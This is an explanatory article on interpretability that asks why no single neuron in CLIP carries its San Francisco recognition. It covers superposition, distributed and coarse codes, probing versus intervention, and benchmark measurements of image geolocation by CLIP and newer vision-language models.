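# Capabilities that resist localization to any unit or direction in a network

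## The missing San Francisco neuron and the terms needed to discuss it

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on data. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, often try to match a skill to a part of the network, such as a component that responds to dogs or to one politician. They have succeeded for many skills, but networks also have some skills for which nobody has found a matching part.

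The standard example is CLIP, a model OpenAI announced in January 2021 that scores how well a caption fits an image. That March, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described neurons in CLIP that respond to the same idea in different forms. A Spider-Man neuron fires for the costumed character, comic-book drawings and a picture of the word "spider". Other neurons respond to regions of the world, emotions or famous people. In a companion post, OpenAI reported that the researchers had run their own photos through CLIP and noticed that it could often tell when a picture came from San Francisco, and sometimes even named the neighborhood, such as Twin Peaks. They looked for a "San Francisco" neuron but did not find one, and they could not neatly break San Francisco down into simpler units such as "California" and "city".

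### What the investigators claimed

The post guesses that the information sits somewhere in CLIP's internal numbers, "either as a direction or as some other more complex manifold", and recommends the question for further research. It does not rule out that such a direction exists.

The evidence for the skill is also uneven. OpenAI cites tests by CLIP's makers for precise geolocation in general, but it calls its remark about San Francisco neighborhoods an anecdote and gives no photo count or error rate. A more recent test on another city makes the skill plausible. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP, without further training, picks the right one of eight Greater Los Angeles areas 39% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

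A skill is "localized" if a single component or direction carries it, so that reading or removing that component or direction reads or removes the skill. Later retellings of the case tend to conflate three claims of very different strength: that no localized carrier exists, that investigators looked for one and found none, and that their tool could not have found one even if it were there. The 2021 work supports only the second claim, and only for neurons.

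### How CLIP matches images with text

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N = 32,768 images with their captions and compares every image with every caption by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings pictured as arrows. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. Where captions name neighborhoods, the training score improves if the image encoder picks up whatever distinguishes one neighborhood from another.

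To classify a photo, a user writes the possible answers as captions, such as "A photo of Twin Peaks" and "A photo of Chinatown", and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the photo's. Radford and colleagues point out that this procedure is a linear classifier whose weights the text encoder generates from the captions. Each caption's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the photo's rescaled embedding.

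If CLIP correctly prefers one place name to another for a photo, then some weighted sum of the final embedding separates that photo's place from the alternative. This gives the embedding a direction of sorts for the place by construction. But a caption for any concept also produces a weighted sum, so the existence of the sum is weak evidence of how the encoder arrived at the answer. The search for neurons took place one stage earlier, in the last convolutional layer of the image encoder, which an attention step connects to the embedding.

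To link that layer with text, Goh and colleagues used a simplification they call somewhat extreme. They ignored where in the picture each neuron responds and treated the score as proportional to x · (W t), where x lists the neurons' outputs, t is the text embedding and W is a fixed table of numbers. For a given caption, W t supplies one weight per neuron, and the neurons with large weights push the score up. This is the attribution method behind the remark about "California" and "city". When they applied it to emotion words, then used a statistical step that favors short answers and did some cleaning by hand, they got readable sums, such as success plus grumpy for "jealous" and relaxed plus grumpy for "bored". The method gave no similarly simple sum for San Francisco.

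### A network with two neurons

A neuron is a component of a layer that outputs a single number. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and usually passes the total through a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. "Unit" is a broader term for any single component, usually a neuron but sometimes an attention head, which moves information between positions in the input. For a given input, the outputs of all the neurons in a layer form a list of numbers called the activation. If the layer has n neurons, its activation is a point in n-dimensional space.

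Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, San Francisco and night. A photo from San Francisco adds (1, 1) to the neurons' activations before any ReLU, and a photo taken at night adds (1, −1).

| Photo | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Half the sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| San Francisco, night | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Elsewhere, day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsewhere, night | 1 | −1 | 0 |

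Neuron 1 gives the same output for a daytime photo of San Francisco as for a night photo of anywhere else, and neuron 2 gives the same output for San Francisco at night as for anywhere else by day. An investigator who checked both neurons would correctly report that there is no San Francisco neuron. Yet half the sum of the two outputs is 1 for every San Francisco photo and 0 for every other photo. This weighted sum reads the concept off a direction, a fixed line in activation space, which here runs through (0, 0) and (1, 1). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), makes the same point with a rotation. Rotating two neatly separated concepts by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, but no information is lost, and reversing the rotation restores the original separation.

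Whether to expect concepts to line up with neurons depends on the layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a step such as the ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, sets the neurons' axes apart from other directions and encourages concepts to align with them, without guaranteeing it. CLIP partly fits this pattern. Goh and colleagues found its neurons easier to interpret than random directions, but they also stress that the vast majority of people the model recognizes have no neuron of their own and are represented by a combination of neurons. The Donald Trump neuron, for example, fires more weakly for Mike Pence and helps to represent him. San Francisco in the table also has a distributed code, in which a pattern over many units represents the concept and each of those units also serves other concepts.

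Some concepts need more than one number. For example, a position within a city has a north-south part and an east-west part. If a layer of three neurons represents one part along the direction (1, 1, 0) and the other along (0, 0, 1), the possible activations form a plane in the three-dimensional space. A flat region spanned by several directions is called a subspace, and reading the position from this one takes two weighted sums.

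A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape on which activations lie as a concept's value varies. Suppose two neurons encode a camera's compass heading, with north at (1, 0), east at (0, 1), south at (−1, 0), west at (0, −1) and the other headings on the circle between them. Neuron 1 is zero for both east and west. Any other weighted sum of the two neurons also takes almost every value at two different headings, so you can't read the heading from any single direction. But checking whether neuron 1 exceeds 0.9 is enough to tell whether the camera is facing north. The two halves of OpenAI's guess are therefore compatible, since places could lie on a curved surface while one particular city remains readable from a direction.

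A layer with a few thousand neurons has room for only a few thousand perpendicular directions, one per dimension. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to pass five concepts of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the concepts occurred often, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

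The drawback is interference. Neighboring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) shows that when two neighbors are both active at strength 1, a reading along the first returns 1.31, because the second adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31. If concepts are rarely active, neighbors are rarely active together, and a ReLU can filter out much of the remaining noise. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of them.

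All of this still falls under the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions whose contributions add up. Under superposition, a network uses more directions than it has dimensions, but each concept is still encoded as a direction. Elhage and colleagues thought nonlinear codes were generally inefficient for neural networks, but said it was very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks.

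### Present, used, produced

Researchers usually look for a direction with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A direction for San Francisco found this way would show where information about the city is present, but not whether the network uses it.

A probe can read information from a network even when that information has no effect on the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this with a tiny network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three intermediate values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output is a copy of the second value. A probe reads i + j perfectly from the first value, but changing that value doesn't change the output.

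In larger networks, information can be easiest to read at one layer but affect the output more at another. Researchers test whether a network uses information through an intervention, which means changing activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) reports such a test on an 80-layer language model that had to infer how expert its conversation partner was. A probe read the partner's level (one of four) best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy. Adding the difference between two levels to the activations at that layer moved a reading at the last layer by about 1% of the full distance between those levels. The same change at layer 36 moved it by 86%. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because a later change has fewer layers in which to fade, and the experiment covers only one model and 28 synthetic dialogues.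 But the later changes also altered about a third of the five most likely next tokens (the pieces of text the model produces), while changes at layer 8 altered almost none.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports the reverse mismatch in an image model that counts shapes. In the middle layers, probes on the image patches containing a shape recovered the total count poorly. Yet copying such a patch's activation from a two-shape image into the matching position in a one-shape image changed the model's answer from one to two. In the final layers, probes on the same kind of patch exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying the activation did not change the model's answer.

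The remaining question is which weights produce the information. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where the information is helps answer this, using 652 facts in the language model GPT-J. To trace each fact, they scrambled the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", restored the original activations around one layer at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. Separately, they edited weights at various layers to replace the fact with a false one. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. An edit can apparently override a fact from a layer where tracing shows little sign of it, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited weights held the fact before.

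Shi and colleagues grade such evidence more finely, on six levels. The lowest requires only that some readout beats a guess made without the activations. The highest requires an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions that were not used to build it. In the San Francisco case, CLIP names the city from the photo, which shows that the information is present at the output but little else. The neuron search was meant to find where the information is present one stage earlier, and attribution was meant to identify which neurons the final step uses. The passage on absent concepts does not discuss the weights.

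### The explanations in competition

Perhaps San Francisco has a direction that doesn't line up with any neuron, as in the table above. This is the most ordinary possibility, and superposition gives a reason to expect it, because the layer has only about 2,560 neurons, far fewer than the places, people and things in 400 million captions. If so, a weighted sum of neurons should pick out San Francisco photos, and removing the direction from the activations should damage the network's ability to recognize them and little else.

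A related possibility is that nothing in the network is specific to San Francisco. Steep streets, bay windows, fog, Californian plants and shop signs may each have their own features, shared with many other places, and the network may represent the city only as their combination. A weighted sum of these features would also work, so a successful linear readout cannot distinguish the two accounts. They differ in whether anything remains after the general features are subtracted. Attribution did not yield "California" plus "city", which is evidence against the simplest combination of this kind. It is much weaker evidence against a combination of thirty weak features, which would also have looked untidy.

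CLIP might instead arrange places on a curved surface in activation space, like a bent map. San Francisco would then be a patch of that surface, and Twin Peaks a smaller patch inside it. An orderly relation between positions on the surface and geographic locations would be evidence for this. Finding a direction that singles out the city would not refute it, as the compass example shows.

The skill could also lie in a computation spread over many parts, none of which contains anything recognizable as the city. Early layers, late layers and attention heads might each shift the answer slightly, so that removing any one of them would barely change it. How concentrated CLIP's computation looks depends on the choice of unit. Bu and Gandelsman (2025) split the contributions of neurons in this family of CLIP models according to the attention head they pass through. Only a sparse set of these neuron-head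 pairs contributed significantly to the output. Each pair acted roughly like a single direction in the embedding, and some stood for sub-concepts of their neuron. This makes it less likely that the computation is extremely spread out in the final stage, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers built what those neurons carry.

Finally, the search may have been too weak. Goh and colleagues concentrated on one layer of a mid-sized model and labeled neurons mainly by the images and words that excite them most. They acknowledge that their plots of what a neuron responds to show its precision but not its recall, so they would easily miss a neuron that fires faintly for a rare category. Which regions get a neuron also seemed to vary by chance between CLIP models, so a neuron absent from this model might be present in another.

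Stronger tools can also miss information that is present. Shi and colleagues consider a single neuron to which one concept adds 1 and another subtracts 1. If each occurs independently in 5% of inputs, the best linear readout explains only half of the variation in either concept, and it does no better when they become rarer. A readout that takes positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second explains about 95%, and errs only when both occur together. An investigator who relied on the linear readout would record a weak signal for a concept that can be recovered almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues give a similar caution about their Los Angeles results. Simple classifiers trained on CLIP's fixed image features did hardly better than CLIP with no additional training, but they note that low accuracy from such a readout does not imply that the regional information is missing.

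## Measuring the skill before looking for what carries it

"CLIP recognizes San Francisco" could mean that the model can pick the city from a list of ten, or that it can tell Twin Peaks from Chinatown. These tasks need different amounts of information, and whatever carries the skill has to hold enough for the task in question. A measured score, which OpenAI's 2021 remark about neighborhoods did not include, also gives later experiments a baseline. If removing a direction from the activations makes the answers worse, an investigator needs the earlier score to tell by how much.

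### How much information a place takes

Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Naming one of about 200 countries takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. The Earth has about 149 million km² of land, enough for 74.5 million neighborhoods of 2 km² each, so picking one takes log₂ 74,500,000 ≈ 26 bits. Locating a real photo takes somewhat fewer bits, because people take far more photos in San Francisco than in Siberia, and a guesser who knows this can favor the likelier places.

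The list of options matters as much as the size of the place. Choosing among ten San Francisco neighborhoods takes only 3.3 bits because the list already narrows the location to that city. A model could do well on that test and still fail to identify San Francisco without the list.

A detector that either fires or stays silent supplies at most one bit. Giving every 2 km² of land its own detector would take 74.5 million detectors, far more than any CLIP layer has neurons. In principle, 27 yes-or-no properties could together identify any one of those areas, if each property halved the remaining land. So the finer the skill, the less likely each place is to have its own neuron. However, the number of bits doesn't determine the number of directions, since a single activation value can have many distinguishable levels.

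### What CLIP scored

Radford and colleagues built the Country211 test from Flickr photos with GPS coordinates, using 200 training photos and 100 test photos for each of 211 countries. When CLIP chose among captions naming the countries, a large version (ViT-L/14) was right 32.7% of the time and a smaller one (ViT-B/16) 23.3%, compared with 0.5% for guessing. A linear classifier trained on the image encoder's output scored 42.9% with the larger version and 33.3% with the smaller. The score thus depends on both the model and the readout, and an investigator should measure the same model they plan to search.

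These scores set a lower bound on how much information the activations contain about the country. For 211 equally common countries, Fano's inequality, which links error rates to information, gives a minimum of about 1.6 bits at 32.7% accuracy and about 2.3 bits at 42.9%.

For finer distances, Radford and colleagues used IM2GPS, a 2008 test in which the answers are coordinates. The table gives the percentage of photos that CLIP and two systems built for geolocation, PlaNet and ISNs, placed within each distance of the true location. It also gives the number of bits needed to pick out a circle of that radius from all the land on Earth.

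| Within | Bits | CLIP | PlaNet | ISNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 25.5 | 13.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| 25 km | 16.2 | 32.9% | 24.5% | 43.0% |
| 200 km | 10.2 | 43.0% | 37.6% | 51.9% |
| 750 km | 6.4 | 62.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% |
| 2,500 km | 2.9 | 79.3% | 71.3% | 80.2% |

Because CLIP doesn't output coordinates, Radford and colleagues compared each test photo's embedding with those of one million reference images and copied the coordinates of the nearest one. This readout is nonlinear, since the answer stays the same while one reference image is nearest and jumps when another becomes nearest. The embeddings of San Francisco photos could be scattered in many separate regions, and the method would still work. So the 13.9% result shows that photos taken near each other often have similar embeddings, but it doesn't show that any place has a direction in embedding space. The link from embedding to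 coordinates also comes from the reference images, not from CLIP's weights.

Specialized systems have since scored much higher on this test. *GeoMetric* (2026) lists one, TransLocator, with 19.9% of its guesses within 1 km of the correct location and 48.1% within 25 km.

### Current models

The newest benchmarks mostly test vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol for the coordinates of 4,536 Flickr photos and 5,000 street-view images, without giving them reference images.

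| Photos | Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.3% | 41.0% | 70.3% |
| Flickr | GPT-6.1 Sol | 17.2% | 29.0% | 56.3% |
| Street view | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.0% | 15.7% | 64.5% |
| Street view | GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.1% | 11.7% | 53.4% |

The choice of photos changes the street-level score by a much larger proportion than the country-level score, and this holds for GPT-5.5 too. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on two collections. It placed 19.2% of the photos in IM2GPS3K, an older public test, within 500 m of their true location, but only 5.3% of 2,524 photos from Foursquare check-ins. Within 750 km, the scores were 81.4% and 67.5%.

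Scores show the same drop from coarse to fine when models have to name the place. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, reported that OpenAI's o1 named the right country for 84.5% of 1,602 Street View images and the right city for 14.2%. In *GeoAgent* (2026), models scored between 52.4% and 81.2% on countries and between 14.3% and 50.1% on cities. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, let 23 models look and move around in an offline copy of Street View. The five best at naming places got the country right in 81.5–88.9% of cases and the street in 27.3–45.5%, which is three to five correct answers on only 11 street questions.

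The same benchmark includes 42 rounds from the world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess locations from Street View. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, equivalent to an error of about 207 km. The better of the two human finalists in each round averaged 4,770, equivalent to an error of about 70 km, although the humans had one minute per round and a map to click on.

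A model can have a skill and still score low on such tests. GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points on another 80 locations because it often declined to answer, and refusals count as zero. When it did answer, it averaged 4,324. The second figure is the better starting point for someone searching its activations for geographic knowledge, though the model may have answered mainly the easy questions.

### What can imitate the skill

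A model might do well because it was trained on the test photos. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near-copies of their test images and found them for 21.5% of the images in Country211, the largest overlap in any of their 35 datasets. Yet the overlap raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, perhaps because the text paired with these copies often didn't mention the location. The training data for newer models is usually secret, so researchers look for indirect signs. *Pinpoint* (2026) says that IM2GPS3K and the Flickr test photos, both released in 2017, are probably in the training data of CLIP and later models.

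If a model had memorized the photos' coordinates, many of its guesses should be almost exact. *Where or Who?* reports that only about 0.5% of each model's guesses for the Flickr photos fell within 10 m of the true spot. For a lookup system whose database contained about a tenth of the test photos, the figure was 14.4%. The models are therefore unlikely to have copied coordinates wholesale, but a model could still remember that a photo showed a certain city. New photos are a stronger control, and *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes an automated procedure that can rebuild its test of 109 sites, six of them in San Francisco, from images taken after any chosen date.

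A test photo can also resemble reference photos for reasons unrelated to the place. The street-view test keeps its test images at least 1 km from every training image, but 98% of them come from accounts that also supplied training images. Images from one account often share a camera and a region. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the reference set so that no account appeared on both sides, and compared it with a random set of the same size. They assigned each test image the location of the reference image with the most similar features in StreetCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to geolocation. This gave the correct country 69.6% of the time with the random set and 42.4% with the separated one. CLIP's own IM2GPS score comes from the same kind of lookup, so part of it could reflect who took the photo. The two vision-language models use no reference set and kept their scores, though their training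 data may well include photos from the same accounts.

Zhang and Wang count sites, not images, as their independent cases, because several images of one street show the same buildings and lead to the same errors. The same precaution applies to training a probe. If one image of a street is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe may only have learned to recognize that street.

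Readable text is another shortcut. CLIP can read to some extent, and a vision-language model may get a location from a shop sign that it could not get from the hills behind it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, collected 525 ordinary outdoor photos and removed famous landmarks and direct indications of the location, but kept ordinary signs. Among the photos that Gemini 3 Flash placed within 1 km, its written reasoning cited signs in 69.2% of cases. For less precise hits, it cited plants and climate more often, each in 75.4% of cases. When the researchers erased revealing details from the photos, GPT-5 mini's score within 1 km fell from 17.0% to 10.9%, while its score within 25 km fell only from 48.4% to 44.0%.

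Some dashboard cameras print GPS coordinates onto the image, so in the extreme case the text gives the exact location. *Where or Who?* found coordinates in 274 of the 5,000 street-view images, or 5.5%. Reading them could account for most of the 7.0% of Gemini's guesses that fell within 1 km in the table above. After the researchers excluded those images, only 0.4% of its guesses fell within 100 m. Catching every such image is hard. Zhang and Wang had a person and an AI model independently check 429 candidate images, nine of which contained coordinates. The person excluded eight, one of them only because the model had flagged it. Both missed the ninth, which by luck never entered the test.

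A model can sometimes find a photo's location without using the scene it shows. An image file can carry GPS coordinates in its metadata, so a careful test gives the model only the pixels. Mao and colleagues also remove Street View's address box and road labels from the images. The question can also reveal the location. Zhang and Wang told models, truthfully but vaguely, that a photo was taken near some named place. When the image was illegible, the typical error equaled the distance between that place and the true location, which means the models were repeating the hint. *GeoContext* therefore includes a version of each question without the hint.

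Web search moves part of the skill out of the network, so the simple control is to switch it off. Mao and colleagues found that search improved the championship scores of only 7 of 13 models. With search, Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its score, mostly because it stopped declining to answer, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero in every round. In an earlier test by Jay and colleagues, results from Google's reverse image search cut GPT-4o's country accuracy from 80.4% to 3.7%.

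### When the place first appears in the model's own text

A vision-language model writes its answer one token at a time and reads each token back as input for the next, so it can work out a location in written steps. *Not Where You Think* describes GeoTrace, a method that makes these steps explicit. The first prompt tells the model to list visual clues without guessing the location. The second has it settle on a country, then a state, city, neighborhood and street, with web searches along the way. In one example, the model listed three store names and the look of an upscale outdoor shopping center, then narrowed the location to the United States, Texas, Austin and finally the Domain Northside development.

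While the model processes the image, its activations may represent the stores and the architecture but not Austin. A representation of the city may appear only after the model has written down the clues and searched the web. In that case, an investigator who probed the early activations for Austin would find nothing, even with a working probe and a model that reliably gives the right answer.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues compared GeoTrace with simpler prompts on GPT-5 mini. The scores are the percentage of photos within each distance.

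| Method | 1 km | 25 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 7.6% | 39.2% | 86.3% |
| Direct question with web search | 11.1% | 37.5% | 83.4% |
| GeoTrace | 17.0% | 48.4% | 87.1% |

The structured procedure more than doubles the street-level score of a direct question and hardly changes the continent-level one. Web search explains part of the gain, but GeoTrace also scores higher than the direct question with search added. This fits the idea that the model has a rough location early on and works out the precise one in writing. However, the direct question isn't a clean comparison, because GPT-5 mini can write hidden reasoning before it answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol could also reason before giving the answers scored above. The prompt asked only for coordinates, but both models ran at a medium reasoning setting, with room for thousands of tokens.

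The model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer. Jay and colleagues sorted the clues in such texts into 12 categories, but warn that a model may use details it never mentions. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) hypothesizes that models don't narrow a location down step by step as a person would. GeoTrace's step-by-step progression from country to street isn't evidence against this, because the prompt requires it.

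An investigator can control for written reasoning by turning it off, requiring the model to output the coordinates first, and measuring how much of the skill remains. They can also record the activations after the model processes the image but before it writes anything, and check whether a probe can read the place from them. If the place is readable only later, they can replace the city's name in the written reasoning with another and see whether the final answer changes to match. CLIP needs none of these controls because it writes no text. It computes its embedding in a single pass, so whatever it uses to distinguish Twin Peaks from Chinatown must be in its activations.

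## Looking for single neurons and attention heads

A search of CLIP's activations usually begins with single units, because a layer has only a few thousand of them, few enough to examine individually. For each unit, the investigator collects the inputs that activate it most, synthesizes others that activate it, and traces its contribution to the output. The investigator then removes the unit and measures how much the network's performance drops. OpenAI's account of its San Francisco search mentions the first three steps but not the removal.

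### The search, step by step

The investigator runs a large set of images through the network and looks at the ones that produce each unit's highest outputs. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues did this with photos and with pictures of English words. Of a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, meaning that the neurons responded to several unrelated things. The other 6% made no sense to them. One polysemantic neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

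A neuron's strongest responses can be misleading about the rest. Goh and colleagues labeled more than 400 images that activate an East Africa neuron to different degrees, without seeing how strongly each image activated it. The strongest responses were to flags and country names, but the medium ones, which are far more common, mostly tracked people's ethnicity. A neuron that matters for San Francisco could likewise respond most strongly to images of something else.

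Someone who already has a target in mind can work in the other direction, by gathering photos of San Francisco and comparing each neuron's output on them with its output on other photos. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used an index for such comparisons:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average output for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for San Francisco and 1 for everywhere else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to San Francisco scores 1. The index gives low scores to units that carry a little information about many cities, since their averages differ little from class to class.

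With only a few photos, some neurons will look like candidates by chance. A neuron unrelated to San Francisco has a 1 in 126 chance of ranking five San Francisco photos all above or all below five other photos. Among 2,560 such neurons, about 20 would separate the ten photos perfectly, so any candidate needs a second test on new photos.

Synthesis starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's output. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) trace the method to work by Dumitru Erhan in 2009. Synthesis helps separate the features that excite a unit from those that merely appear alongside them in photos. A neuron in an older image network responded to both cars and cat heads, which could have been because headlights look like cats' eyes. But the synthesized images contained a complete cat head with whiskers and the chrome and corners of a car,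 so Goh and colleagues concluded that the neuron responded to two unrelated things. When a unit has several triggers, however, the procedure often blends them into nonsense or shows only one. Goh and colleagues therefore added a term that steers the image toward a theme, such as architecture or text. They also found it hard to make synthesis work on the largest CLIP models.

The attribution formula described earlier handles the third step for CLIP's last convolutional layer. Because the formula rests on a simplification, Goh and colleagues checked it for their emotion words. They fed the network a blank image, raised the activation of the neuron with the largest weight for a word, and confirmed that the word's score went up. They also built a classifier for ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, using only three neurons per class on average. The right answer was among its top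 five predictions 56.4% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but shows how much a few neurons can contribute. This kind of attribution follows only the direct path to the output, so it misses any effect that a unit in an earlier layer has through later layers.

To remove a unit, researchers hold its output at a fixed value, usually zero or its average over many images, and rerun the test. The choice affects the result. In networks trained on small photos, Morcos and colleagues found that substituting the average did more damage than substituting zero. A small drop in performance is hard to interpret. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that if several units duplicate a property, removing any one of them has little effect even when the property is essential. Later layers can also compensate for the missing unit.

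### Region neurons and location heads

Goh and colleagues examined single neurons in CLIP and found many that respond to geographic regions. These region neurons respond to a place's name, buildings, wildlife, clothing and best-known people, and often to the matching part of an unlabeled world map. The regions range in size from the Northern Hemisphere, whose neuron responds to moose and coniferous forest, to the US West Coast and New York City.

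"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes neurons in CLIP that respond to geographic regions. In the model it studies most, 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer, had only geographic words among the five words that activated them most. The paper estimates that about 4% of the layer, or about 100 neurons, is regional when it includes neurons with implicit links, such as one for Canada that responds to "hockey". On a looser definition, the estimate is up to 8%. The Country211 test covers 211 countries, and CLIP does far better than chance on it, so many countries must be represented by something other than a neuron of their own.

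Every CLIP model examined has an Australia neuron, but some seem to lack a UK neuron, and in those models a Europe neuron appears to respond to the UK instead. The neurons also don't form a consistent hierarchy. The Europe neuron fires for the names of European cities, but the United States neuron generally doesn't fire when the West Coast neuron does. The network may therefore not represent San Francisco as the sum of "United States", "California" and "city". Some neurons for other concepts also respond to places. An entrepreneurship neuron fires weakly for California on a map, and an angel neuron responds to "Los Angeles".

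OpenAI searched a convolutional version of CLIP. Other versions use a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and moves information between them with attention heads. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, examined three such models, trained by the OpenCLIP project on public data. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so researchers can calculate how much each head adds to the final embedding. When they replaced the direct contributions of all attention layers except the last four with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, so they focused on those four layers, which have 64 heads in the model they studied most closely.

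A procedure called TextSpan labels the heads. It starts from 3,498 image descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT, and converts each into a direction with CLIP's text encoder. For each head, it picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across many images. It then removes that direction from the output and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats. The table lists paraphrases of some of the top descriptions for four heads.

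| Layer and head | Top descriptions |
|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro; Cyprus; Seoul |
| Layer 22, head 13 | Thailand; the Netherlands; southeastern US; Australian bush; Spain |
| Layer 22, head 2 | city park; home interior; subway station; busy street |
| Layer 20, head 11 | Beijing; retro color filters; cyberpunk look; street fashion |

The first two heads respond to geographic location, the third to types of scene, and the fourth has no single role. For a photo of the Eiffel Tower, the output of layer 22, head 13 best matches the description of a photo taken in Paris, and the patches showing the tower contribute most. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) also reports a location head in its study of six related models.

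A location head is much less specific than a San Francisco neuron would be. A neuron outputs one number, but each head in this model adds a 768-dimensional vector to the embedding, and different places correspond to different directions of that vector. Finding the head narrows the search to a small part of the network but doesn't identify what distinguishes San Francisco from Seoul. TextSpan also can't label a head with a place that none of its descriptions mention.

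The evidence that these heads matter comes from the Waterbirds dataset, in which photos of waterbirds and landbirds are pasted onto water or land backgrounds. CLIP often mistakes a bird for the kind that matches its background. When Gandelsman and colleagues removed the direct contributions of all the heads they had labeled as responding to geography or scenes, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five tries. In a larger model, removing the labeled heads raised it only from 37.2% to 43.3%. So the labels predict something about what the heads do, but a test with lakes and forests is weak evidence about how CLIP names a city.

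A search over finer units, such as the neuron-head pairs that Bu and Gandelsman studied, might still find the missing city. For example, one neuron responds to butterflies, while its path through head 21 responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. Similarly, a West Coast neuron could have a path that responds mainly to San Francisco. But Bu and Gandelsman caution that many of these paths also respond to unrelated things.

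### Why a precise concept may have no unit

Even a perfect search would fail if the network has no unit dedicated to the concept. The simplest example is coarse coding, a distributed code in which each unit responds to a very broad set of cases.

Suppose a layer has 20 units that are each either on or off. They can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns, enough to give about a million places one each. Each unit is then on for half of the places. An investigator who listed the places that turn on unit 7 might find San Francisco among them, but would rightly conclude that neither unit 7 nor any of the other 19 is a San Francisco unit, since each responds to about half a million places.

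A weighted sum can still pick out San Francisco. It gives a weight of +1 to every unit that is on for the city and −1 to every unit that is off. If nine units are on for the city, its score is 9. Any other pattern lacks at least one of those nine or has an extra unit on, so it scores 8 or less. A little noise in the units could erase this small margin.

The effect of removing a unit depends on how many of the possible patterns the network uses. If it uses all of them, removing one unit makes every place indistinguishable from exactly one other, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. If it uses only 1,000 patterns, chosen at random, and the readout ignores the missing unit, only about one place in a thousand becomes ambiguous. An investigator who removed the units one at a time would then find that none of them seems to matter, although together they carry the entire skill.

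This code is limited because its units can represent only one place at a time. For a photo of a dog on a San Francisco street at night, a network has to represent several concepts at once, which superposition allows. The capacity of superposition depends on how close to perpendicular a large number of directions can be.

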